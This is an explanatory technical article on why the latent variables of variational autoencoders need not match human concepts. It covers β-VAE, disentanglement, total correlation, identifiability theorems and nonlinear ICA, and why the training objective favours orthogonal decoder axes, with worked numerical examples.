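# Why the latent variables of variational autoencoders do not reliably match human concepts, and how to read a code that is a probability distribution

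## What a variational autoencoder learns, and what matching a human concept would mean

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that compresses each item in a data set, such as an image, into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the item from that list. Kingma and Welling introduced the design in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Researchers call the numbers latent variables, or latent dimensions, because the data does not include them. The network gets only the raw data, and training determines what each number responds to.

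Much of the interest in VAEs comes from the hope that their latent variables will match human concepts. If one variable followed the angle of a head and another the hair style, a person could read the code of a face as a description, or turn the head by changing a single number. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, obtained variables much like these from photographs of celebrities. When they trained an ordinary VAE on the same photographs, changing its variable for head angle also changed the person's expression, glasses and gender.

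This raises two questions. Why do latent variables fail to match human concepts, or match them in one trained network but not in the next? And what is a person reading when they read an item's code, given that a VAE encodes each item as a probability distribution rather than a single point?

### From an image to a code and back

The usual small example is *dSprites* (2017), a set of synthetic images from Matthey, Higgins and colleagues. Each image has 64 by 64 pixels and contains one white shape on a black background. Five properties vary: the shape (square, ellipse or heart), its size (6 values), rotation (40 values), and horizontal and vertical position (32 values each). Every combination occurs exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. A property that someone varied to produce the data is called a generative factor. Unlike a collection of ordinary photographs, dSprites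 comes with the value of every factor for every image, so a researcher can check which factors a network has recovered. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues describe the dataset as a "unit test" for this purpose.

An image in dSprites has 4,096 pixel values, but five numbers describe it completely. A VAE receives only the pixels, not the five numbers, and has a fixed number of latent dimensions, often ten for this data set.

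The encoder, a neural network, first maps an image's pixels to two numbers for each latent dimension, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. These define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the values of that dimension. Together, the distributions for all the dimensions form the image's posterior, or encoder distribution, which covers the code values that could plausibly have produced the image. An ordinary autoencoder gives only one number per dimension.

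A random draw follows. For each dimension the VAE computes

z = μ + σε

where ε is fresh noise from a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The resulting list is the sampled code, and it differs every time the same image goes through. The list of means on its own is the mean code, which stays the same. Writing the draw in this form has a practical purpose: all the randomness sits in ε, so training can adjust μ and σ by ordinary gradient methods. Kingma and Welling found one draw per image enough, as long as each training step used a batch of around 100 images.

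The decoder, a second neural network, then maps the sampled code back to an image, or more exactly to a probability for each pixel that it is white. Training adjusts both networks so as to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over the data:

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term, the reconstruction term, measures how probable the decoder makes the original image x, averaged over draws of z. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder distribution q(z|x) departs from the prior p(z), a fixed distribution that is usually a standard Gaussian in every dimension. Kingma and Welling's formula had no β, which is equivalent to setting β = 1. Higgins and colleagues added β as an adjustable multiplier, and a VAE with such a multiplier, usually above 1, is called a β-VAE.

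*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats each latent dimension as a noisy channel from encoder to decoder, and the KL term as an upper limit on how much information the channel carries per image. If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every image, the channel carries no information and its KL term is zero. To carry information, the encoder has to spread the means of different images apart or shrink the standard deviations, and both raise the KL term. Because β multiplies the KL term in the loss, a larger β penalizes carrying information more heavily.

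For a single image and a single dimension the cost has a simple closed form:

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

Suppose the encoder of a VAE with two latent dimensions assigns an image the means μ = (1.2, 0.03) and the standard deviations σ = (0.1, 0.98). For the first dimension, the formula gives ½(1.44 + 0.01 + 4.605 − 1), or about 2.53 nats. (A nat is a unit of information, equal to about 1.44 bits.) Of this, 0.72 comes from the mean's distance from zero, and the remaining 1.81 comes from the code's precision, since σ is far below 1. For the second dimension, the formula gives about 0.001 nats.

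Passing the image through the network twice shows the difference. With noise values of 0.5 and −1.3, the sampled code is (1.25, −1.24). With −0.8 and 0.9, it is (1.12, 0.91). The first coordinate hardly changes, so the decoder can use it. The second is almost pure noise, so for this image the first dimension is in use and the second is not. If β were 4, the penalty for the first dimension would be about 10.1 nats instead of 2.53, and using it would improve the overall objective only if it improved the reconstruction term by more than that.

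Trained VAEs often split their dimensions this way across the whole data set. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, formally define the split. A dimension is active if σ² is far below 1, and passive if μ² is far below 1, σ² is close to 1, and changing the dimension does not change the decoder's output. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, describe a third kind, mixed dimensions, which behave as active for some images and passive for others. A near-zero KL divergence on one image therefore does not prove that a dimension is passive in general.

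By the common test, a dimension is active if the variance of its mean across the data set exceeds 0.01. This cut-off is arbitrary, but when Clapham and colleagues compared it with their own calibrated criterion on 180 trained models, the two classified fewer than 1% of dimensions differently. Passive dimensions vary very little, but that variation can still carry information. After correcting for its tiny scale, Clapham and colleagues could decode some generative factors from the means of passive dimensions.

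Passive dimensions are not a defect in themselves. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports that on dSprites, a β of 4 can switch off three to five of the ten latent dimensions and still leave enough for the five factors. It also reports problems on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where ten binary attributes left no spare dimensions.

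The order in which properties enter the code depends on how much they help the reconstruction. Burgess and colleagues showed this with a simplified model that received the true dSprites factors directly, each blurred by an adjustable amount of noise. They raised the total information allowed through from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats, the model used all of it for the two position factors. It added size at around 6 nats, and the reconstructions showed the right shape at 15.4 nats and the right rotation at 23.8. This order suits pixel reconstruction, because a shape drawn a few pixels off matches the original badly. But most people describing one of these images would presumably name its shape first.

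### Latent traversals, disentanglement and total correlation

To find out what a latent dimension does, researchers usually look at a latent traversal. They encode one image, hold every dimension but one at its encoded value, move the remaining dimension in steps from −3 to 3 (three standard deviations of the prior in each direction), and decode at each step to get a row of pictures. For the two-dimensional code above, a traversal of the first dimension would show some change, perhaps in the shape's size, and a traversal of the second would show the same picture at every step. A person then looks at the row and names the dimension after what changed. Because a traversal starts from one image, it does not establish on its own that the dimension has the same effect on other images.

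Burgess and colleagues used traversals on an even simpler data set with only two factors, in which a blurred dot appears at different places on a black background. A standard VAE spread the two factors over four latent dimensions, and in its traversals the dot moved smoothly for a while, then jumped elsewhere or appeared twice. A β-VAE with β = 150 used two dimensions, one for each direction, and the dot moved smoothly along both.

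A code is disentangled if each latent dimension responds to only one generative factor. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines this precisely using interventions. For every latent dimension, there must be some factor such that, when that factor is held fixed, forcing the other factors to new values doesn't change the dimension's value.

This definition allows more than one dimension to represent the same factor. In the original β-VAE result on dSprites, with β = 4 and ten latent dimensions, Higgins and colleagues found one dimension for horizontal position, one for vertical position, one for size and two for rotation, which seemed to hold the cosine and sine of the angle. Each rotation dimension responds to one factor, so both meet the definition. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses a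 stricter definition, in which a disentangled model should have only one latent variable for each factor, and its score falls when two dimensions share a factor.

Disentanglement is also relative to a chosen list of factors. None of the five dimensions that Higgins and colleagues describe represents shape, and Chen and colleagues treated shape as noise when they scored models on dSprites. A model can therefore do very well on the chosen factors without having a separate variable for the property a viewer would mention first.

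Total correlation is a different idea that often travels with disentanglement. It measures how far several variables are from being independent, and it is zero when they are independent. For a VAE the calculation starts by pooling the encoder distributions of all images into one distribution, q(z). Total correlation is then

KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) q(z₂) … q(z_d))

which compares the pooled distribution with what it would be if its d dimensions had nothing to do with one another. Chen and colleagues call the name unfortunate, since the quantity measures dependence in general and not only correlation.

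They also proved that the VAE objective already includes total correlation. Averaged over the data, the KL term splits into three parts: the information that the code carries about which image it came from, the total correlation, and the distance of each dimension from its prior. Raising β penalizes all three more heavily, including the information that the decoder needs. Chen and colleagues proposed increasing the penalty on total correlation alone. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) introduced a similar model, FactorVAE, which adds a separate penalty on total correlation to the ordinary VAE objective.

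Both proposals rest on the idea that independent variables are likely to be meaningful, but independence does not make a code disentangled. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that older techniques such as principal component analysis can turn data into independent variables that do not in general line up with the generative factors. In addition, the formula concerns sampled codes, and the same model's mean codes can be correlated even when its sampled codes are not.

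### Three things that "matching" can mean

Someone who says that a latent variable "means size" may be claiming that the variable appears in every training run, that it corresponds to a factor that produced the data, or that it corresponds to what people call size. It is easy to mistake evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a code that is "consistent" across training runs from one that is also consistently "correct" about the true factors. A model has statistical identifiability if every run that reaches the best possible value of the objective gives the same code, up to a simple transformation and a small tolerance. It has structural identifiability if every such run gives the code that corresponds to the true factors, again up to a simple transformation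 and a tolerance. Both definitions assume unlimited data and perfect training. On this account, disentanglement is the special case of structural identifiability in which the true factors are independent of one another.

Much depends on which transformations count as simple in the phrase "up to a simple transformation". The mildest transformation that Nelson and colleagues consider reorders the dimensions and flips some of their signs. This shouldn't matter to anyone interpreting a code, because horizontal position means the same thing whether it is in dimension 2 or dimension 6, and whether it runs from left to right or from right to left.

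Rolínek and colleagues illustrate the effect of rotation with an imagined ideal code for faces, which has one variable each for head angle, skin brightness and hair length. After rotation, the first variable is 0.75 times the head angle, plus 0.25 times the skin brightness, plus 0.61 times the hair length, and the other two are similar blends. Reconstructions can be just as good, because a decoder can undo the rotation, but no variable matches a single feature any more. Proving or measuring that a code is stable "up to rotation" therefore doesn't justify naming its individual variables.

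Even if each dimension of a code represents the same thing in every training run, the dimensions can fail to match the factors that produced the data. Suppose that a VAE trained on dSprites always used one dimension for the sum of the horizontal and vertical positions and another for their difference. In every run, the traversals would show the shape sliding along the same two diagonals. The model would be statistically identifiable in the strongest useful sense, and retraining it to check an interpretation would confirm the interpretation. Yet the dimensions would not match the separate horizontal and vertical positions used to produce the images. If every run did recover the true factors, all the runs would necessarily agree with one another.

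Structural identifiability is harder to achieve because it depends on how the data were generated as well as on the model. Nelson and colleagues illustrate the sort of assumption they need with a white square that moves sideways across a frame. A small step to the right turns a thin strip of pixels white on one side and an equally thin strip black on the other, and the amount of change is the same wherever the square is. Distances between images then correspond to distances in position, and a method can use this correspondence. If the size of the square also varies, the same step changes more pixels for a large square than for a small one, so the correspondence becomes approximate. Nobody can check such an assumption directly for photographs, because the true factors are not available. Some assumption is still necessary, because recovering the factors from the data alone is provably impossible.

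A human concept here means a property that people recognise and have a word for. It may or may not be one of the generative factors. The program that drew the dSprites images used a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, while a person might say "in the corner", which depends on both. The angle of rotation is a generative factor for every image, but a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so a viewer cannot tell some of its angles apart.

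Marconato and colleagues argue that this match, which they call alignment, requires more than disentanglement because it depends on who is reading. An explanation for a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which most patients would not understand. Two readers can also apply the same word differently, so labels from an existing data set do not guarantee that a variable means what its name suggests to a particular reader. Human concepts also do not have to be independent. Marconato and colleagues allow concepts to influence one another in arbitrary ways, and they point out that even properties that can change separately may be correlated in a data set, for example because of how it was collected.

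Age and gender, for example, can vary separately, but a collection of photographs might contain mostly older men and younger women. Two latent variables that followed age and gender faithfully would then be dependent, and a penalty on total correlation would count against them. Higgins and colleagues trained a β-VAE on celebrity photographs and found a single latent variable that ran from an elderly man to a younger woman. They present it as one of the factors that the model discovered. It may well be a real regularity in those photographs, but most people would not recognise it as a single concept.

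In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a related point about language models, where researchers also look for readable variables. If the sentiment and topic of a text always change together in the data, no method can recover them as separate variables from those data, however clearly people distinguish the two. They add that an identifiability result shows which structure a method can reliably recover, but does not establish which concepts exist. Some of the recovered structure may have no name in any human vocabulary, and describing it could require new words.

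## Proofs that data alone do not fix the latent axes

No method can recover the generative factors from the data alone, and collecting more data does not help. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different settings of its parameters always produce different distributions of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a hidden number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then reports heads if the number is above zero and tails otherwise. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 6. Someone who watched a billion tosses would know the ratio precisely but still could not tell these two settings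 apart. Likewise, VAEs with different latent axes can produce the same distribution of data.

### Rotating a Gaussian code

With d latent dimensions, the density of the standard Gaussian prior depends only on how far a code lies from the origin:

p(z) = (2π)^(−d/2) · exp(−½‖z‖²)

A rotation changes no distances from the origin, so it leaves this distribution exactly as it was.

Suppose that a model of the dSprites images has two latent variables, z₁ for horizontal position and z₂ for size, and that one image has the code (1.2, 0.4). Turning the axes by 45° gives two new variables:

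u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  and  u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The same image now has the code (1.13, −0.57). The old and new codes both have a squared distance of 1.6 from the origin, so they are equally probable under the prior. The new variables, like the old ones, each have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of the new variables is half the difference between the variances of z₂ and z₁. Both variances are 1, so the covariance is zero, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. The total correlation is therefore zero before and after the rotation.

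A new decoder first undoes the rotation, turning (1.13, −0.57) back into (1.2, 0.4), and then draws the same image. The two models generate every possible image with the same probability, so they fit any data set equally well. But their traversals look different. Raising u₁ by 1 moves the old code from (1.2, 0.4) to (1.91, 1.11), so the shape slides sideways and grows at the same time.

Hyvärinen and colleagues also explain the problem by counting. In classical factor analysis, the observed variables are linear mixtures of Gaussian factors. With ten factors and ten observed variables, the mixing matrix has 100 entries. Gaussian data contain no information beyond their means and covariances, and ten variables have only 55 distinct variances and covariances. That leaves 45 degrees of freedom in the matrix undetermined, the number needed to specify a rotation in ten dimensions.

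The argument concerns the distribution of the data, but a VAE's training objective also depends on its encoder. The encoder has a separate variance for each latent variable, which makes the objective favour some rotations of the latent axes over others. This is why trained VAEs often have orderly axes.

### Two equally good codes for age and gender

Dai and Wipf (2019) show in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models* that the problem arises even without Gaussians or rotations. They imagine a data set of faces that vary in only two ways (young or old, and female or male) and compare two codes, each with two binary variables.

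| Face | First code (z₁, z₂) | Second code (z₁, z₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Young woman | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Old woman | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Young man | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Old man | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the four faces are equally common, the two variables are independent in both codes, because each combination of values corresponds to one face. In the first code, z₁ is gender and z₂ is age. In the second, changing z₁ while z₂ stays at 0 turns a young woman into an old man. Dai and Wipf argue that without labels, there is no basis for choosing the first code over the second with any type of generative model.

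In the second code, z₁ is 1 for both old faces and 0 for both young ones, so a person who compared codes with faces would correctly call it "age". But a person who looked at a traversal of z₁ would see age and gender change together. This happens because z₂ is 1 for old women and young men, a grouping with no everyday name, so changing age while holding z₂ fixed also changes gender. The apparent meaning of a variable in a traversal therefore depends on the other variables in the code.

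### Changing the prior

The rotation argument uses the symmetry of the Gaussian, so choosing a prior without that symmetry works as a remedy when the decoder is linear. Take two independent variables spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that their values fill a square. After a 45° rotation, the values fill a diamond. At u₁ = 0, u₂ can be anything between −1.41 and 1.41, but at u₁ = 1.3 it has to lie within about 0.11 of zero. Because the range of u₂ depends on u₁, the rotated variables are not independent, and a method that searches for independent variables can reject them.

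Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of methods built on this idea. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) restates Comon's theorem that the independent sources behind a linear mixture can be recovered, except for their order and scale, if at most one of them is Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that a sum of independent variables is usually closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA can find the sources by looking for the least Gaussian directions in the data.

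A VAE's decoder is a neural network and can bend the latent space as well as rotate it. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that a non-Gaussian prior then gives no protection. Their Theorem 1 covers any prior with a density whose dimensions are independent, provided that there are at least two of them. For every such prior, there are infinitely many invertible functions f with two properties:

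- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Every variable in f(z) responds to every variable in z. Formally, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is nonzero for all i and j, at almost every point.

To construct these functions, the proof first replaces each latent value with its percentile under the prior, then replaces each percentile with the standard Gaussian value at that percentile. The code now has a standard Gaussian distribution, which rotations and reflections preserve, so the proof can apply any rotation or reflection whose matrix contains no zeros. Reversing the first two steps then returns the code to the original prior. Only the rotation or reflection mixes the variables, because every other step treats each one separately.

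For example, we can apply the 45° rotation from before to two independent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1. The code (0.9, 0.6) becomes (1.28, 0.25) on the Gaussian scale, then (1.09, −0.73) after the rotation, and finally (0.86, 0.23) back on the 0-to-1 scale. If the first variable falls from 0.9 to 0.7 while the second stays at 0.6, the result is (0.71, 0.42), so changing one original variable changes both new ones. The new code still fills the square evenly, and its variables are still independent.

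Suppose a method learns a perfectly disentangled code. By Theorem 1, a second model generates the same data from factors f(z), and the learned code is completely entangled relative to those factors. The method's only input is the data, so it produces the same code whichever model is the true one, and that code must fail to disentangle the factors of at least one of them.

The theorem does not establish how often trained VAEs will be entangled, and Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to find out what happens in practice. They also say that real data may have structure that a method can exploit. They conclude that success requires inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some solutions over others, in both the model and the data. The model must be biased toward a particular set of solutions, and those must be the true solutions for the data. The theorem does not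 apply to methods that use information besides the images, such as labels or the order of frames in a video. It covers only priors with independent dimensions, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for others.

Preferring simple decoders may not eliminate the entangled alternatives, even if they look contrived. Dai and Wipf, who give a nearly identical construction, argue that the alternative decoder need not be more complex than the true one, except in special cases. Their example is a decoder restricted to linear maps plus a shift, which cannot absorb the bending steps. The problem then reduces to ordinary ICA, which has an essentially unique answer. For a deep network, "simple" would have to be defined so that the true decoder is the simplest, and that would be a further assumption about the data.

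### The older result on nonlinear ICA

Locatello and colleagues present their theorem as consistent with what researchers on independent component analysis (ICA) already knew. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; journal version 1999), Hyvärinen and Pajunen had shown that if the mixing function can be anything, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they differ in more than trivial ways such as order and scale. The 2019 theorem added an explicit recipe for two codes that are completely entangled with each other.

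*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) summarises a construction from the older work that makes independence look even weaker as a guide. For any two random variables x₁ and x₂, there is a function of both that is independent of x₁. With height and weight, for example, the first component could be a person's height percentile, and the second their weight percentile among people of exactly the same height. The second component is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of the first. Together, the two components determine both height and weight.

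Starting from weight instead gives a different pair of components. If height and weight are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.6, a person of average weight who is one standard deviation taller than average gets the code (84, 23) when height comes first and (50, 89) when weight comes first. Both codes have independent components, and nothing in the data favours either. The 2018 paper points out that if independence were the only requirement, any observed variable could count as an independent component, which it calls absurd.

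According to *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021), the construction gives independent components even when the true sources depend on each other, and these components are in general still mixtures of those sources. A total correlation of zero is therefore poor evidence that a model has found the factors behind the data, because a flexible enough encoder can reach zero on almost any data.

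### Indeterminacy transformations

So far the examples show that alternative codes exist, but not how many kinds there are. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, describe the full set. Suppose that two models, with decoders f_a and f_b, give exactly the same distribution of data. Take a code from the first model, decode it with f_a, and then find the code that the second model would need to produce the same output. The resulting map from codes to codes,

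A(z) = f_b⁻¹(f_a(z))

is an indeterminacy transformation. It works like a dictionary that translates the first model's codes into the second's.

By their Theorem 2.2, a map belongs to the set exactly when two of the permitted decoders could produce it in this way and it turns one permitted prior into another. Ruling out some decoders, some priors or both can therefore only shrink the set. In factor analysis, the decoders are linear and the prior is always the standard Gaussian, so the set contains only rotations and reflections. Stretching an axis would change the prior. Linear ICA allows any independent non-Gaussian sources, so the set includes stretching but generally not rotation.

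An ordinary VAE has a fixed Gaussian prior and a very flexible decoder, so many transformations of its codes besides rotations leave the model equally good. One example is a twist that turns each code by 45° times its distance from the origin. The point (1, 0) turns by 45° to (0.71, 0.71), and (2, 0) turns by 90° to (0, 2). Each circle around the origin maps onto itself, so the Gaussian stays the same, but a straight traversal in one model becomes a spiral in the other. Two equally good models can differ by such a twist, and no rotation would then line up their codes.

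Xi and Bloem-Reddy apply this to traversals. They call a task identifiable if equivalent models always give the same result. For most models, a traversal is not identifiable. Two equivalent models produce the same pictures for every image, dimension and size of shift only if their codes differ by no more than a constant offset, which rules out even a rotation. Some other tasks are identifiable under weaker conditions. For example, a test of whether an observed variable is independent of a latent one gives the same answer after any invertible rescaling of that latent variable.

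The theorem assumes that the decoder never maps two codes to the same output. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) note in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* that VAEs need not satisfy this assumption. They also prove that, when it holds, some relations between codes are identifiable, such as distances measured along the decoder's outputs. Even one passive dimension breaks the assumption, because the decoder ignores its value. This limits the full description of the set, but the axes are still not identifiable, because the rotation argument works for any decoder.

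### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

Proving uniqueness requires shrinking this set with an assumption about the prior, the decoder or the available data. The proofs differ in what they leave undetermined and in how much of the assumption a user could check.

**An observed auxiliary variable.** Some data sets come with extra information about each item, such as a class label, the time of recording or the laboratory it came from. Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) use this information in the identifiable VAE, or iVAE, whose prior can differ between groups. A relabelling then has to work for every group at once. Suppose two latent variables are independent in both of two groups, with variances (1, 1) in group A and (4, 1) in group B. The 45° rotation leaves group A unchanged but gives the two variables a correlation of −0.6 in group B. Requiring independence within each group can therefore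 rule out the rotation.

As Xi and Bloem-Reddy restate it, the theorem applies to priors from the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian. Such a prior is described by K statistics, for example the value and the square of each latent variable. If at least K + 1 groups have priors that differ in sufficiently varied ways, any two equivalent models agree on these statistics up to an invertible linear transformation and an offset. With ten latent variables whose means and variances both change, K is 20, so the theorem requires at least 21 groups. If only the means change, the statistics are the latent variables themselves, so one model's latent variables can still be linear blends of the other's. Khemakhem and colleagues obtain stronger results by also assuming that the decoder and its inverse are smooth.

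A user can count the groups and check whether the fitted priors differ in enough directions, but cannot check that the true factors follow priors of this form or that they produce images in the same way in every group. In photographs grouped by decade, for example, cameras and film change as well as faces.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that fixing the priors of K + 1 suitable groups in advance, instead of learning them, removes the remaining ambiguity, so every perfect fit gives the same code. But that code depends partly on which priors are chosen, and Xi and Bloem-Reddy describe how to choose them as an open question. A research team could pick the priors arbitrarily and get a unique code without any reason to think its axes are meaningful. In the terms of Nelson and colleagues, that would be statistical identifiability without structural identifiability.

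**A mixture prior and a piecewise-affine decoder.** Kivva and colleagues (2022), whose work Xi and Bloem-Reddy list among the restrictions on the prior, need no labels. They assume that the latent codes form a mixture of Gaussian clusters and that the decoder is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the latent space into regions and only stretches, rotates and shifts within each one. Many common networks are piecewise affine, including those with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. An affine map turns a Gaussian cluster into another Gaussian cluster, but a non-affine map generally does not, so these assumptions exclude the smooth warping that Locatello and colleagues use. If the decoder also never maps different codes to the same output, the code is unique up to an affine transformation.

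This rules out twists, but an affine transformation can still rotate the axes or blend them in other ways, so the basic result does not justify naming individual variables. Someone who builds a model knows whether it has a mixture prior and ReLU units, but may not know whether the process that produced the data has the same form. A good fit is evidence that the model's distribution matches the data's, which only partly supports the conclusion that the process has that form.

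**A restricted decoder.** Other proofs mainly restrict the function that turns factors into data. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) reports that Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved, for two factors, that the solution is unique up to rotation if this function is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* later proved a more general result for conformal maps. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* also gives conditions on the function alone that identify the factors up to their order and a separate invertible rescaling of each one.

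The version closest to autoencoders assumes that the decoder preserves distances. If two such decoders produce the same set of outputs, the translation between their codes also preserves distances. It can therefore rotate, reflect or shift the code, but not bend or twist it. ICA can remove the rotation if the factors are independent and not Gaussian. Nelson and colleagues credit Horan and colleagues (2021) with first proposing to combine distance preservation with ICA, for the case where distances are preserved exactly.

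The faces from Dai and Wipf's example show how distance can distinguish the two codes. Suppose that a change of age and a change of gender each alter an image by one unit, in unrelated ways. The young woman is then 1 unit from the old woman and 1.41 units from the old man. The first code has the same distances. In the second, the young woman is 1.41 units from the old woman and 1 unit from the old man, so a decoder that preserves distances could not use it.

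Real decoders preserve distances only approximately, and Nelson and colleagues measure the departure with a number L. Over short distances, a step in the code may change the output by at most a factor of 1 + L more or less than its own length. Their Theorem 1 also assumes that retraining always gives the same outputs. It then guarantees that the codes from two perfect training runs agree, up to a rotation, reflection and shift, within

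ε = c · Δ · √(2L + L²)

where c and Δ do not depend on the model. The square root makes the guarantee weaken quickly. It equals 0.14 for L = 0.01, 0.46 for L = 0.1 and 1.73 for L = 1. Cutting a small distortion to a hundredth of its size reduces the permitted disagreement only to about a tenth.

Theorem 2 adds a step that rescales the code so that its dimensions are uncorrelated with equal variance, followed by ICA. If two runs agree up to a linear transformation, to within a tolerance ε, the processed codes agree up to the order and signs of the dimensions, to within Kε + K′ε². The constants K and K′ depend on the spread of the code and on the measure ICA uses to detect non-Gaussianity. Training a standard VAE, however, pulls its codes towards a Gaussian, for which ICA cannot choose between axes.

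Both theorems concern agreement between runs, while Theorem 3 concerns the true factors and requires much stronger assumptions. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that generates data from them must be smooth, invertible and nearly distance-preserving, and the autoencoder must reconstruct the data perfectly. Under these conditions, the code after ICA matches the true factors within a tolerance, except for their order and sign.

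Nelson and colleagues call the difficulty of testing the distance assumption the main limitation of their work. A user can partly check this assumption for a trained decoder by measuring how much small steps in the code change the output at many sample points. Nelson and colleagues argue that common ways of stabilising training already make networks more likely to satisfy it. The user can also check whether the recovered variables look non-Gaussian. But the assumption that Theorem 3 makes about the data remains untested for real photographs, because their true factors are unknown. A test on synthetic images, where the factors are known, does not show whether photographs behave the same way.

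### Generative factors are not yet concepts

Xi and Bloem-Reddy observe that researchers who aim to recover true factors make the philosophical assumption that the latent variables are objectively real and that the model contains the process that produced the data. Even if both are true, any guarantee applies only to generative factors, which need not be human concepts.

Latent variables can fail to match human concepts even when every assumption of the strongest theorem holds. For example, a program could fill each image with a single colour by choosing the amounts of red, green and blue independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. These amounts are independent and non-Gaussian, and the distance between two images is exactly proportional to the distance between their amounts. Theorem 3 of Nelson and colleagues therefore applies, so a perfectly trained autoencoder followed by ICA would recover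 red, green and blue. A person looking at the same images would more likely describe a colour as pale or dark, or as orange or brown, and each of those descriptions depends on all three amounts.

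## Mathematical analysis of which axes the training objective prefers

The data alone cannot determine a VAE's latent axes, but the encoder's noise can favour some axes over others, because how much it worsens the reconstruction depends on how the axes are oriented.

Rolínek and colleagues worked out which axes the training objective prefers for VAEs whose active dimensions have very little noise. Their argument uses only some calculus and one inequality about vectors.

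### What noise costs on each axis

Take one image with mean code μ. If the noise is small, the decoder is nearly linear around μ:

Dec(μ + σε) ≈ Dec(μ) + Jσε

J is the decoder's Jacobian, a table with one row for each pixel and one column for each latent dimension. Column cᵢ lists how fast each pixel changes as dimension i increases. Its length ‖cᵢ‖ is the dimension's stretch, or how much the whole image changes per unit increase in that dimension.

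The noise in one dimension is independent of the noise in the others, so the expected squared error that it adds to the reconstruction is a simple sum:

σ₁²‖c₁‖² + σ₂²‖c₂‖² + …

Suppose that the decoder treats each pixel as Gaussian with variance s². The reconstruction cost is then the squared error divided by 2s². For an active dimension, σ² is tiny compared with −ln σ², so the KL term is close to ½(μ² − ln σ² − 1). The μ² parts add up to the code's squared distance from the origin, which a rotation does not change. The part of the cost that depends on the noise is

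Σ [ ‖cᵢ‖²σᵢ² / (2s²) − ½ ln σᵢ² ]

The first term penalizes noise, and the second penalizes precision. The sum is smallest when σᵢ² = s²/‖cᵢ‖², so a dimension with a large effect on the image gets little noise. With these noise levels, the first term equals ½ for every dimension, and the total is

½ Σ ln ‖cᵢ‖² + a constant

The loss is therefore lowest for the axes with the smallest product of column lengths. Hadamard's inequality states that the product of the lengths of several vectors is at least the volume of the slanted box they span, and equals it only if the vectors are perpendicular. Rotating the latent axes changes the columns but not this volume, so the product is smallest when the columns are perpendicular, meaning that different latent dimensions change the image in perpendicular directions.

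Rolínek and colleagues prove a version for a whole data set. They hold the KL term and the reconstructions from mean codes fixed, then minimize the logarithm of the error that noise adds. At every minimum, the columns are orthogonal at every image. The theorem assumes the axes can turn freely at each image, but a real network has to produce all these rotations with one set of weights. The result therefore shows what training favours, but doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. On five data sets, the simplified KL term stayed within 3% of the true value for at least the last 90% of training.

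### A case with two dimensions

Suppose a VAE has two latent dimensions and s² is 0.01. The squared stretch is largest, at 4, in one direction of the latent space and smallest, at 1, in the perpendicular direction. These two directions are the decoder's principal directions.

| Latent axes | Squared column lengths | Cost, ½ Σ ln ‖cᵢ‖² |
|---|---|---|
| Along the principal directions | 4 and 1 | 0.693 nats |
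| Turned by 10° | 3.91 and 1.09 | 0.725 nats |
| Turned by 45° | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.916 nats |

The squared lengths add up to 5 each time, but their product is smaller when they are unequal. Along the principal directions, the encoder can use a noise variance of 0.0025 where precision matters more and 0.01 where it matters less. At 45°, precision matters equally in both dimensions, so the best variance is 0.004 for each. The difference in loss is 0.223 nats per image. In a β-VAE, the best noise variance and the difference in loss are both multiplied by β, so with β = 4 the difference is 0.89 nats.

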